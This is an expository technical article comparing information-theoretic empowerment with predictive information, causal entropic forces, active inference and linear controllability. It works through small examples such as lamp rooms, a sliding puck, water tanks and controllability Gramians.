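# Empowerment compared with predictive information, causal entropic forces, expected free energy and controllability

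## What does empowerment measure, and what counts as a connection to it?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's possible actions can influence what it later senses. The agent can be anything that acts and senses, such as a robot, an animal or a simulated creature on a grid. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as an all-purpose utility function in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Engineers usually write a new score for each task, such as reaching an exit or keeping a pole upright, but the formula for empowerment stays the same across tasks. Maximizing it roughly means keeping the agent's options open.

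Several other quantities, some of them older, sound much like empowerment, and some researchers hold that they are the same or nearly so. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) states that its empowerment-based approach generalizes earlier attempts to formalize intrinsic motivation, meaning behavior without an external reward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats empowerment and two of its alternatives as variants of one idea. Such a claim can mean anything from an equation that always holds to a similarity in wording, and we need exact definitions to tell which.

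### The loop and the units of measurement

Empowerment is defined for an agent and its world, which interact in a loop of discrete time steps. At each step the agent has a sensor reading, S, and performs an action, A. The action and the current state of everything else, R, produce the next state of the world, which produces the next sensor reading. S, A and R are random variables because the world may be noisy. R includes the agent's body insofar as it affects what an action does.

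An agent's influence on the world counts toward its empowerment only if the effects reach its own sensor. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, directly or indirectly, they will never know they have this control, and it adds nothing to their empowerment.

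Influence needs a unit, and the unit is the bit. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information is how many bits one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

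Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call conveys 1 bit. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, whichever side came up, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain and the call conveys 0.531 bits. If the friend calls out heads or tails at random, the call conveys nothing. The measure is symmetric, so knowing the coin's result reduces uncertainty about the call by as much as knowing the call reduces uncertainty about the result.

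KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are equal:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin is 0.531 bits. In the other direction it is 0.737 bits, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The first figure matches the information in the unreliable friend's call because mutual information is itself an averaged KL divergence, as Kiefer sets out step by step. It compares the distribution of Y for someone who knows X with the distribution of Y for someone who does not. When the coin shows heads, the friend calls "heads" with probability 0.9, while over all tosses the friend calls it half the time. The divergence between those two distributions is the information in the call.

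Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution achieves. Suppose the person now places the coin by hand, heads or tails, and the same unreliable friend reports it. A person who always places heads sends 0 bits, because the input never varies. One who places heads nine times in ten sends 0.211 bits. An even mixture sends 0.531 bits, more than any other mixture, so that is the capacity. Capacity depends only on the channel and, unlike mutual information, has a direction. Klyubin and colleagues stress that capacity is a causal notion because it presupposes complete control over the input.

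### From capacity to empowerment

Empowerment is the capacity of one particular channel. The sender is the agent's actuator, the receiver is the agent's own sensor at a later time, and the world is the wire between them. For a horizon of n steps and a present world state r,

Eₙ(r) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S | r)

where S is the sensor reading after the last action. The formula of 2005 did not carry the state r. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first eight years, separate the general version from this state-dependent one, and an agent that wants to compare situations needs the latter.

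Two details of the definition matter for almost every comparison. First, the action sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes them in advance and does not react to anything it senses while carrying them out. Second, the probabilities have to describe what happens when someone sets the action, not what tends to accompany it. Otherwise, a man who takes an umbrella whenever clouds gather would count as influencing the rain.

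Mutual information is H(S) − H(S|A), so a state has high empowerment when the agent's actions can produce varied readings and each action largely determines which reading follows. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has no empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues contrast this agent with one that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states. The second agent has "two futures to choose from", or 1 bit of empowerment.

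Without noise, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. On an infinite grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step and log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, for five. Klyubin and colleagues then add a box that the agent can push. Near the box, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because routes that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even near the box.

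With noise, one has to search for the best probability distribution over action sequences. The standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal weight on every sequence and repeatedly shifts weight toward those whose outcomes differ most from the average. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out, the computation needs nothing from neighboring states, but each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions; five actions over ten steps already make almost ten million sequences. Linear systems with Gaussian noise allow a shortcut called water-filling, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses.

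### What the agent could do, and what it does

The maximization in the formula describes what the agent could do, not what it will do. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the best input distribution "a device for scoring the state".

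An agent uses empowerment by moving to states where it is higher. The 2008 paper demonstrates this with a classic control problem, a pole hinged to a cart. At each moment the controller can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. It works out which state would follow each push, computes the ten-step empowerment of that state from all 1,024 sequences of ten further pushes, and takes the push that leads to the higher value. The controller keeps the pole up without being given that goal. A fallen pole, or one past a critical angle, ends up in the same place whatever the cart does, so its empowerment is zero. Some leaning poles that are swinging back toward the vertical score up to 0.07 bits more than an upright pole at rest, but the controller cannot reach those states by its own pushes.

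Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) observe in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* that an agent with a given body can raise its empowerment only by moving to more empowered states. Klyubin and colleagues had also allowed for changing the agent's sensors and actuators, and used this approach to evolve sensor layouts in simulation.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the quantity defined above, from effective empowerment, the information that a policy actually transmits to the future. It illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment walks down one of the trails. According to the paper, most of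 the learning algorithms that invoke empowerment in large problems maximize the effective kind. A result about one kind therefore need not hold for the other, even where both are simply called empowerment.

### Four test rooms

Claims about these quantities are easier to check in an example small enough to compute by hand. Imagine four rooms, each with two buttons and four lamps. At every step the agent presses one button, exactly one lamp lights, and the agent sees which one. Which lamp lights depends only on the current press.

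In the switch room, the first button lights lamp 1 and the second lights lamp 2. In the noisy switch room, each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.9 and the other button's lamp with probability 0.1. In the random room, each of the four lamps is equally likely to light, whichever button the agent presses. In the dead room, lamp 1 always lights. The table gives the values for an agent that presses each button half the time.

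| Room | Entropy of the lamp | Entropy left for someone who knows the press | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Noisy switch | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Pressing each button with equal probability is the best choice in the switch rooms. In the noisy one, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's state remain after a press, whichever button the agent favors. The agent can therefore do no better than make the lamp's state as varied as possible, and two states allow at most 1 bit of variety. In the random and dead rooms, every mixture of presses gives zero bits. A longer horizon doesn't change these results, because the lamp's final state depends only on the last press.

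The random and dead rooms have the same empowerment but are at opposite extremes of entropy. In the random room, the lamp is as unpredictable as it can be with four lamps, while in the dead room it is entirely predictable. A quantity that ranks the random room above the dead room or the switch room is therefore not the same as empowerment, even if it is described in similar terms.

Similar channels occur in less artificial settings. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, compute the empowerment of a single site in the Ising model, a lattice of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. A site can flip or not, and it senses the energy of its links to its four neighbors. Flipping usually reverses the sign of that energy, so the site has 1 bit of empowerment, as in the switch room. When two neighbors point up and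 two point down, the energy is zero whether or not the site flips, so the site has zero empowerment, as in a dead room.

### The other quantities

The ideas compared with empowerment here come from robotics, physics, neuroscience and control engineering. Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and future of a process, often simplified to that between two successive sensor readings. A causal entropic force pushes a system toward states from which the distribution over future trajectories has greater entropy. The maximum occupancy principle is the proposal that agents maximize the summed future entropy of their actions and states. Active inference is a theory in which perception and action both minimize a free energy defined by the agent's model of the world. It ranks policies by expected free energy, which is the sum of the expected uncertainty of observations and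 the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. Controllability, the oldest of these ideas, means that suitable inputs can bring a system from any state to any other.

### Kinds of link

The tightest link is an identity, which means two expressions are equal wherever both are defined. Ji and colleagues prove one for a version of empowerment in which the agent may react along the way and the process stops at a random time. Among all distributions over future states, one central distribution minimizes the largest KL divergence to it from any distribution the agent can bring about. That minimized divergence, the radius, equals the empowerment. The same geometry works in the test rooms. In the noisy switch room, the two buttons give the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over lamps 1 and 2. The center is (0.5, 0.5), and each distribution lies 0.531 bits from it. In the random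 room, both buttons give the same distribution, so the radius is zero. With an identity, everything carries over, including values, rankings of states, best actions and any theorem about either side. But this identity holds only for the version of empowerment in the proof, and changing the horizon or what the agent can sense may break it.

A special case is an equality that holds only under a condition. The standard example is the count of reachable outcomes, whose logarithm equals empowerment when the world is deterministic. Results that hold for every channel also hold for deterministic ones, but the converse can fail. The random room has four reachable lamps, so the logarithm of the count is 2 bits, but its empowerment is zero. When someone writes that one theory "generalizes" another, they are describing this kind of link, and the reader needs to know the condition and how often interesting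 systems meet it.

Some connections hold only in a limit, where the two quantities approach each other but the condition for equality is never met exactly. In the noisy switch room, empowerment is 0.531 bits at an error rate of 0.1, 0.919 bits at 0.01 and 0.989 bits at 0.001. As the error rate approaches zero, empowerment tends to 1 bit, the base-2 logarithm of the number of lamps. This logarithm is a fair approximation near the limit, provided one knows how near. If two states differ clearly in the limit, they keep their order once the error is small enough. If they tie in the limit, a little noise can put either one ahead, and an agent that always picks the higher score will act on the difference.

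A bound limits a quantity from only one side, so it may not help rank states. For example, an agent with two buttons can have at most 1 bit of one-step empowerment. This holds in all four rooms, so it can't help choose among them. Ji and colleagues give a lower bound for an agent that learns a set of skills, receives a random reward that favors no state in advance, and picks the skill that best suits that reward. In worlds with finitely many states, its average reward is at least about half the information the skills carry about the future, measured in natural-logarithm units. They call this "a lower bound, not a ranking result" and give a counterexample. From one state, the agent can reliably reach either of two end points. From another, it can aim at three but often lands on the wrong one. Empowerment is higher in the first state, but the average reward after adapting to random rewards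 is higher in the second. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, because a state can have unlimited empowerment while all its skills earn nearly the same smooth reward.

A shared algebraic form is a weaker connection than any of these, and probably the most common source of overstated ones. Predictive information and empowerment are both mutual informations, and both can be written as variety minus unpredictability. But when Chen and Prokopenko computed the two on the same Ising lattice, predictive information was highest when neighboring magnets influenced each other weakly, and empowerment was highest when they influenced each other strongly. They also note that almost any expression of the form energy plus or minus a constant times entropy can be taken for a free energy, and that the free energy of active inference is not the thermodynamic one.

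A common form does allow techniques to carry over, such as a way of splitting a formula or an algorithm for optimizing it, but the algebra still needs checking. Kiefer casts empowerment as a kind of free energy, starting from the entropy of the agent's policies minus the entropy of the observation given the policy. If a policy is a single press and the agent uses both buttons equally, this expression gives the right answer in the two switch rooms. However, it gives −1 bit in the random room and 1 bit in the dead room, although the mutual information is zero in both. The expression mixes the two correct decompositions of mutual information and agrees with them only when policies and observations have equal entropy.

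The last kind of connection is similar behavior without a derivation. Klyubin and colleagues measured ten-step empowerment in every cell of a ten-by-ten maze and compared it with the average shortest path from that cell to all the others. Cells with high empowerment mostly had short average paths, so an agent in that maze could use either measure to find central places. This match is a reason to look for a theorem, but by itself it doesn't justify predictions about a different maze. Klyubin and colleagues note that a predator would make the two measures differ. Once it has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect, as in the dead room, so empowerment falls to zero while the average distance to the other cells stays the same.

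## How is empowerment related to controllability in linear systems?

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes empowerment as an information-theoretic generalization of two ideas from control theory: controllability, which concerns an agent's influence on its environment, and observability, which concerns what its sensors can pick up. The connection to controllability is best examined in linear systems, where the channel capacity that defines empowerment has an exact formula. The formula contains the controllability Gramian, a matrix that control engineers use to calculate how much energy it takes to steer a system. This links empowerment directly to the Gramian, but the link to controllability itself, which is a yes-or-no property, is much looser.

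### Reachable states and the rank test

A linear system in discrete time follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

The state x is a list of d numbers that completely describes the system, and u is the input the agent applies. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, and the matrix B determines how the input affects the state.

The state of a puck sliding along a line on frictionless ice consists of its position and velocity. At each step, the velocity adds to the position and the input adds to the velocity, so A = [[1,1],[0,1]] and B = [0,1]. Engineers call this system the double integrator. If the puck starts at rest at the origin, one input changes only its velocity, so the reachable set after one step is a line. Two inputs, u₀ and u₁, bring it to position u₀ with velocity u₀ + u₁. The agent can therefore reach any position p and velocity v in two steps by choosing u₀ =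 p and u₁ = v − p, so the reachable set after two steps is the whole plane.

The same reasoning works for any linear system. After n steps, the state is

xₙ = Aⁿx₀ + Aⁿ⁻¹B u₀ + … + AB uₙ₋₂ + B uₙ₋₁

The last input acts through B, the one before it through AB, and so on. If the inputs are unlimited, the reachable set contains every linear combination of these columns, shifted by Aⁿx₀. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aᵈ⁻¹B] has full rank, meaning that its columns span all d dimensions. This standard test goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. Steps beyond d add no new directions, because every higher power of A is a linear combination of I, A, …, Aᵈ⁻¹. For the puck, B = (0,1) and AB = (1,1) span both dimensions, so the system is controllable.

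Two water tanks with no pipe between them fail the test if the agent can fill or drain only the first. Let the state be the two levels, measured from a reference mark, and let each unit of input raise the first level by 2. Then A is the identity matrix, B and AB are both (2,0), and no input changes the second level.

### What it costs to reach a state

Real actuators have limited energy, which in this field means the sum of the squared inputs. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, define the controllability Gramian in continuous time, as an integral. For n discrete steps it is the sum

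W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aⁿ⁻¹B)(Aⁿ⁻¹B)ᵀ

*Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) notes that the Gramian W has the same rank as Kalman's matrix, provided the horizon is at least d steps. The Gramian therefore shows whether a system is controllable, and it also determines how much energy is needed to reach each state. The least energy that takes a controllable system from the origin to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of W, and the half-length of each axis is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

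For the puck and two steps, W = [[1,1],[1,2]], with eigenvalues 2.618 and 0.382, so the ellipse has half-lengths of 1.618 and 0.618. Its long axis points toward states in which the puck has moved forward and is still moving forward. Reaching a state at distance 1 in that direction takes 0.38 units of energy. The short axis points toward states in which the puck is ahead of its starting point but moving back. Reaching a state at the same distance in this direction takes 2.62 units, because the second push has to undo the first.

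Engineers often reduce W to a single number. One choice is the determinant, since the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det W, as Sato (2025) points out in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*. (Summers and colleagues print an nth root instead, where n is the number of state variables, which is correct only in two dimensions.) The trace of W⁻¹, divided by d, is the average energy needed to reach a random point at distance 1, which is 1.5 for the puck. The smallest eigenvalue gives the worst case. Some researchers have used the trace of W itself, but *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) warns that maximizing it does not ensure controllability. For example, the tanks' trace over two steps is 8, compared with 3 for the puck, even though the second tank is out of reach.

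### From the Gramian to bits

To compute empowerment we also need a sensor. Suppose that after n steps the agent reads y = xₙ + z, where z is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. The agent may choose its inputs at random, but their average energy must not exceed P. (Many papers call P the power. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues note that its units are those of energy, because the time over which the agent acts is fixed.)

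The capacity is finite only if there is noise and the input energy is limited. Salge and colleagues explain that without noise an agent could encode endless digits in one real-valued input and read them all back, while with unlimited energy it could space its inputs so far apart that the noise no longer mattered. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (2025), which limits a control cost instead of energy, also finds an infinite capacity when any direction of input has zero cost.

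Now write the n inputs as one long list u and put the columns Aⁿ⁻¹B, …, AB, B side by side in a matrix M. The reading becomes

y = Aⁿx₀ + M u + z

and W is simply M Mᵀ. The first term is the drift, the place where the system would end up without any input. Empowerment takes the present state as given, so the drift is a known constant, and subtracting a constant from a reading neither adds nor removes information.

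The next step is to change axes using a singular value decomposition of M, which yields a set of perpendicular input patterns that each move the final state along one axis of the ellipsoid. One unit of energy in pattern i moves the state by √λᵢ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of W for that axis. The puck's strong pattern is a push of 0.85 followed by a push of 0.53 in the same direction, and its weak pattern is a push of 0.53 followed by a push of 0.85 in the opposite direction. Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, it remains independent along the new axes. The channel therefore splits into d simple channels, one per axis, that do not interfere with each other.

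If the agent spends an average energy of Pᵢ on pattern i, the signal along that axis has variance λᵢPᵢ and the reading has variance λᵢPᵢ + σ². Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe × variance), so Gaussian inputs are the best choice. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from that of the reading leaves ½ log₂(1 + λᵢPᵢ/σ²) bits. Empowerment is the sum over all axes under the best division of the energy:

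E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + λᵢPᵢ/σ²), where P₁ + … + P_d = P

Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of energy put into a pattern adds less empowerment than the last. The agent therefore does best to put its energy into the strongest pattern until a little more would add as much empowerment in the second-strongest, then to divide further energy between the two, and so on. The optimal shares are Pᵢ = max(0, μ − σ²/λᵢ), with μ set so that they add up to P. This is the water-filling mentioned in the first section. It is like pouring an amount P of water into a basin whose floor has height σ²/λᵢ under pattern i. The water settles at level μ, and any part of the floor above that level stays dry.

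For the puck with σ² = 1, the floor has heights 0.382 and 2.618. If P = 10, the water level is 6.5. The strong pattern receives 6.12 units of energy and carries 2.04 bits, the weak one receives 3.88 units and carries 0.66 bits, and empowerment is 2.70 bits. If P = 1, the water does not reach the higher part of the floor, so all the energy goes into the strong pattern, and empowerment is ½ log₂ 3.618, or 0.93 bits. An even split would yield 0.73 bits. The weak pattern receives no energy until P exceeds 2.24, although the system is controllable at any energy.

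Two of the sources, Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, mistakenly print the singular values of M in the capacity formula instead of their squares, the eigenvalues of W. With the unsquared values, the puck would have 0.69 bits of empowerment at P = 1 instead of 0.93.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, carry out the derivation for inputs that vary continuously, and they too combine the eigenvectors of the Gramian with water-filling. (Their formulas omit the factor ½, which changes the number of bits but doesn't affect the maximization.) In a stable system the effect of an input fades, so early inputs contribute little to the final state. They show that with a perfect sensor and noisy dynamics, the capacity approaches a finite limit as the horizon grows. The same effect occurs with a noisy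 sensor in one dimension. If a system keeps half of its state at each step and B = 1, then W is 1 after one step, 1.25 after two and never more than 1.33. At P = 10, empowerment rises from 1.73 bits to at most 1.92, however long the agent acts. The puck gains more from a longer horizon because nothing slows it down. A third step raises its empowerment from 2.70 to 3.79 bits for the same total energy.

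### The high-energy limit

Once there is enough energy for every pattern to receive a share, the maximum has a closed form:

E = ½ log₂ det W + (d/2) log₂[(P + σ² tr W⁻¹)/(dσ²)]

As P grows, the term with the trace becomes negligible, and empowerment approaches

½ log₂ det W + (d/2) log₂[P/(dσ²)]

The second part depends only on the number of state variables, the energy and the noise. When these are the same, only the determinant of the Gramian changes the approximation from one system to another. The puck has det W = 1, so the first part is zero. The approximation gives 2.32 bits at P = 10, where the exact value is 2.70, and 5.64 bits at P = 100, where the exact value is 5.69. At P = 1,000 the two agree to within a hundredth of a bit.

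This limit has a geometric meaning. With an energy of 10, the puck can reach an ellipse of area 10π. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, or 1.41, and a disc of that radius has an area of 2π. The ellipse is five times as large, and log₂ 5 is 2.32 bits. In any number of dimensions, the approximate formula is exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the reachable volume and the volume of a noise-sized ball. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also interprets the capacity as the achievable volume of final states. On the grids of the first section, empowerment was the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, and here the noise sets the size of a cell. The picture is only approximate, because P limits the average energy, while the ellipsoid assumes that the energy never exceeds P. At low energy the picture fails altogether.

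In this limit, results about the log-determinant carry over to empowerment. Summers and colleagues studied where to put a limited number of actuators in a large network, with a model of the European power grid as one of their test cases. Trying out every combination quickly becomes impossible. They proved that the log-determinant has diminishing returns: an actuator adds less when others are already in place. It follows that a greedy method, which always adds the actuator that helps most, closes at least 63 percent of the gap between the starting point and the best possible choice. At high energy, the placement with the largest log-determinant is also the one with the highest empowerment, and the guarantee applies as long as the network is controllable to begin with. (Otherwise the log-determinant starts at minus infinity.)

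At lower energies, the proof does not apply directly, because adding an actuator changes how water-filling divides the energy. Giving every input the same fixed energy p avoids this problem. The information is then ½ log₂ det(I + pW/σ²), where I is the identity matrix. Each actuator still adds its own term inside the determinant, so the guarantee holds, and with no actuators the information is zero bits. An even split can only underestimate empowerment, by an amount that depends on the energy. For the puck, it is 0.02 bits at P = 10 and 0.20 bits at P = 1.

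### Where empowerment and controllability part ways

The table compares the puck with the two tanks and with a third system, a delay line with two cells. At each step the delay line copies the second cell into the first and stores the new input in the second, so after two steps it contains the last two inputs and W is the identity matrix. The noise variance is 1 and the horizon is two steps.

| System | Eigenvalues of W | Controllable | Empowerment at P = 1 | At P = 10 | At P = 1,000 |
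|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 2.618 and 0.382 | Yes | 0.93 bits | 2.70 bits | 8.97 bits |
| Delay line | 1 and 1 | Yes | 0.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 8.97 bits |
| Two tanks | 8 and 0 | No | 1.58 bits | 3.17 bits | 6.48 bits |

The tanks have positive empowerment at every energy although half of their state is out of reach, so positive empowerment does not imply controllability. It shows only that the inputs affect the final reading. Nor can one measure replace the other when comparing systems, since the uncontrollable tanks have more empowerment than either controllable system until P reaches about 26. At low energy, empowerment depends only on the largest eigenvalue of W, which is greatest for the tanks.

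The rank determines how fast empowerment grows at high energy. Each doubling of P then adds half a bit for every dimension the agent can reach, which is half a bit for the tanks and a full bit each for the puck and the delay line. In principle, then, one could tell whether a linear system is controllable from how its empowerment grows at very high energies, but not from a single value.

"Very high" can mean impractically high. If a crack lets 1 percent of the first tank's contents seep into the second at each step, the system passes the rank test. But raising the second level by 1 in two steps, while leaving the first where it was, takes an input of 50 followed by one of −49.5, which uses 4,950 units of energy. With P = 10, empowerment is 3.16 bits, almost the same as before the crack, and the second direction would receive no energy until P reached roughly 4,950. Sato makes the same criticism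 of the rank test for large networks, which may be controllable in theory but require so much energy that they are effectively uncontrollable. Empowerment is more informative than the rank test in this respect because it takes the available energy into account.

A system can have more empowerment than another and still be harder to steer. The puck and the delay line have the same determinant, so their unit-energy ellipses have the same area. The delay line takes less energy to steer on average (1 unit against 1.5) and in the worst case (1 against 2.62), but the puck has more empowerment at every energy. This is because tr W⁻¹, which measures the average energy needed, has a plus sign in the closed formula above. If the volume is fixed, a lopsided ellipse helps an agent send as many distinguishable signals as possible, because the agent can favor the direction that takes less energy. An engineer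 who must be able to reach every state equally well would choose the delay line.

Baggio, Rutten and colleagues (2019) found something similar on a larger scale in *Efficient Communication over Complex Dynamical Networks*, although they were not studying empowerment. They asked how much information a stable linear network can pass from input nodes to output nodes when new packets arrive at regular intervals and traces of earlier ones remain. Their capacity formula contains both the controllability and observability Gramians, because the receiver watches the output for the whole interval and not just at the end. In heavy noise, networks that briefly amplify some input directions at the expense of others transmit more than networks that split into independent channels.

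These results depend on the derivation's assumption that the noise is in the sensor. If the sensor is perfect and the noise disturbs each input instead, the dynamics amplify or weaken the noise exactly as much as the signal, so the eigenvalues cancel. Empowerment is then (r/2) log₂[1 + P/(rσ²)], where r is the rank of W. At P = 10, the puck and the delay line both have 2.58 bits and the sealed tanks have 1.73. The cracked tanks also have 2.58 bits, however fine the crack. With this kind of noise, empowerment puts systems of the same size in the same order as the rank test does, and it no longer reflects how hard their states are to reach. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues consider observation noise essential for comparing states, for much the same reason.

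The rank test gives the same answer in any units, but empowerment does so only if the noise is converted to the new units too. People often set the noise variance to 1 instead. If the puck's position is in meters, this means an error of about a meter, and empowerment at P = 10 is 2.70 bits. If someone switches the position to centimeters and again sets the variance to 1, the same puck has 9.10 bits. Empowerment values from two papers are therefore comparable only if the noise, energy, horizon and units match.

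### The same value in every state

In a linear system with fixed noise and a fixed energy limit, every state has the same empowerment. The present state x₀ affects the reading only through the drift Aⁿx₀, which drops out of the calculation, and neither M nor W depends on x₀. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby therefore set the initial state to zero without loss of generality. For example, at P = 10 a puck has 2.70 bits of empowerment whether it is at rest or moving at a thousand units per step.

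A controller that maximizes empowerment would rate every action in such a system equally. It would not stop the puck or keep it near the starting point, and any movement it produced would come from its rule for breaking ties. A longer horizon doesn't help, because it changes empowerment by the same amount in every state. Planning a sequence of actions doesn't help either. In the method of Chung and colleagues, the agent varies its inputs around a planned average sequence, and the choice of average can affect empowerment only by changing how strongly the final state responds to the inputs. In a linear system, that response is the matrix M for every plan.

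Controllability has the same limitation, since it is a property of a whole system and not of a state. Both quantities can help an engineer decide where to put a motor, but in the linear case neither determines what the motor should do. Control engineers specify that separately, with a target or a cost function.

Empowerment can guide an agent's behavior only if it differs between states, which could happen if the noise varies from place to place. Suppose that fog covers part of the ice and raises the variance of the sensor noise from 1 to 4. A puck that spends the next two steps in the fog has 1.46 bits of empowerment at P = 10, compared with 2.70 in clear air, so an agent would have a reason to leave. Walls or a limited sensor range would also give some states higher empowerment than others, but the system would no longer be strictly linear. In the pole-balancing experiment that Klyubin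 and colleagues ran in 2008, the difference comes from the dynamics, because the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle.

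## What does empowerment measure in nonlinear systems?

In a nonlinear system, the effect of an action depends on the state, so an agent can have more empowerment in one state than in another. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues compute empowerment by treating the system as linear near each state, which works for smooth systems as long as the actions and the noise are small. Under this approximation, empowerment measures how strongly small actions affect the near future, relative to sensor noise.

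### Uneven ice

Suppose the ice under the sliding puck rises into a dome in one place and sinks into a bowl in another. On the dome, the slope pushes the puck away from the top, adding half the puck's displacement from the top to its velocity at each step. In the bowl, the slope subtracts half the puck's displacement from the lowest point from the velocity. The matrix A is then [[1,1],[c,1]], with c = 0.5 on the dome, 0 on flat ice and −0.5 in the bowl.

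Over two steps, all three places have the same empowerment. A push changes the velocity in the first step and the position in the second, and only in the third does the slope respond to the new position. After three steps, an initial push of 1 has changed the position by 2 everywhere, but it has changed the velocity by 1.5 on the dome, by 1 on flat ice and by 0.5 in the bowl. With a noise variance of 1, the linear formula gives these values for three steps:

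| Place | Eigenvalues of W | Empowerment at P = 1 | At P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the dome | 8.64 and 0.61 | 1.63 bits | 3.75 bits |
| Flat ice | 7.16 and 0.84 | 1.51 bits | 3.79 bits |
| Bottom of the bowl | 6.05 and 1.20 | 1.43 bits | 3.89 bits |

The dome gives a weak agent the most empowerment and a strong agent the least. Its slope amplifies every push in much the same direction, so the reachable ellipse is long and thin. This shape helps at low energy, when the agent uses only the long axis. At high energy the ellipse's area matters more, and that area is largest in the bowl. Above an energy of about 3.4, the bowl gives more empowerment than the dome.

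### The sensitivity matrix

Most machines have no fixed matrix A, so Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues construct a substitute for each state. They first simulate the system from that state with no actions and no noise. At each step of this uncontrolled path they compute the Jacobian J, a matrix of partial derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the present state on the next one. The effect of an action at step r on the state at a later step s is then

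∂xₛ/∂aᵣ = Jₛ₋₁ Jₛ₋₂ … Jᵣ₊₁ gᵣ

Here gᵣ is the immediate effect of the action on the next state, and each Jacobian carries the effect one step further. The sensitivity matrix F contains these products for all the actions and later states in the calculation. At the top of the dome every Jacobian equals A, and the three-step F has the columns (2, 1.5), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

From here the calculation is the Gaussian one for linear systems, with F in place of M:

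E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + ρᵢ²Pᵢ/σ²)

where the ρᵢ are the singular values of F and water-filling divides the energy. (If the authors' code omits the squares, as their printed formula does, their values in bits are wrong. When the sensor gives a single number, however, the ranking of states is still right, because squaring preserves order.) The approximation is linear only in the actions. A different starting state has a different uncontrolled path, with different Jacobians and a different F.

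The Jacobians describe the dynamics only near the uncontrolled path, so the pushes have to be weak enough to keep the system there. The paper treats this as the interesting case anyway, because a strong agent can force a controllable system into any state. As in the linear case, sensitive states have an advantage only if the sensor is noisy.

### Changing the time windows

The matrix F can include any set of action times and any set of observation times. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues therefore define a generalized empowerment with three parameters, which set how long the agent acts, then waits, then observes. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts up to the horizon and observes only the final state. If it instead acts once and observes the whole trajectory that follows, the result is what they call a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing.

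If the agent acts once, waits for a very long time and then observes a single state, the calculation leads to Lyapunov exponents. These are the rates at which small differences between two trajectories grow or shrink. For a single push whose effect after time t is ρ(t), the exponent is

λ = limit of (1/t) ln ρ(t) as t grows

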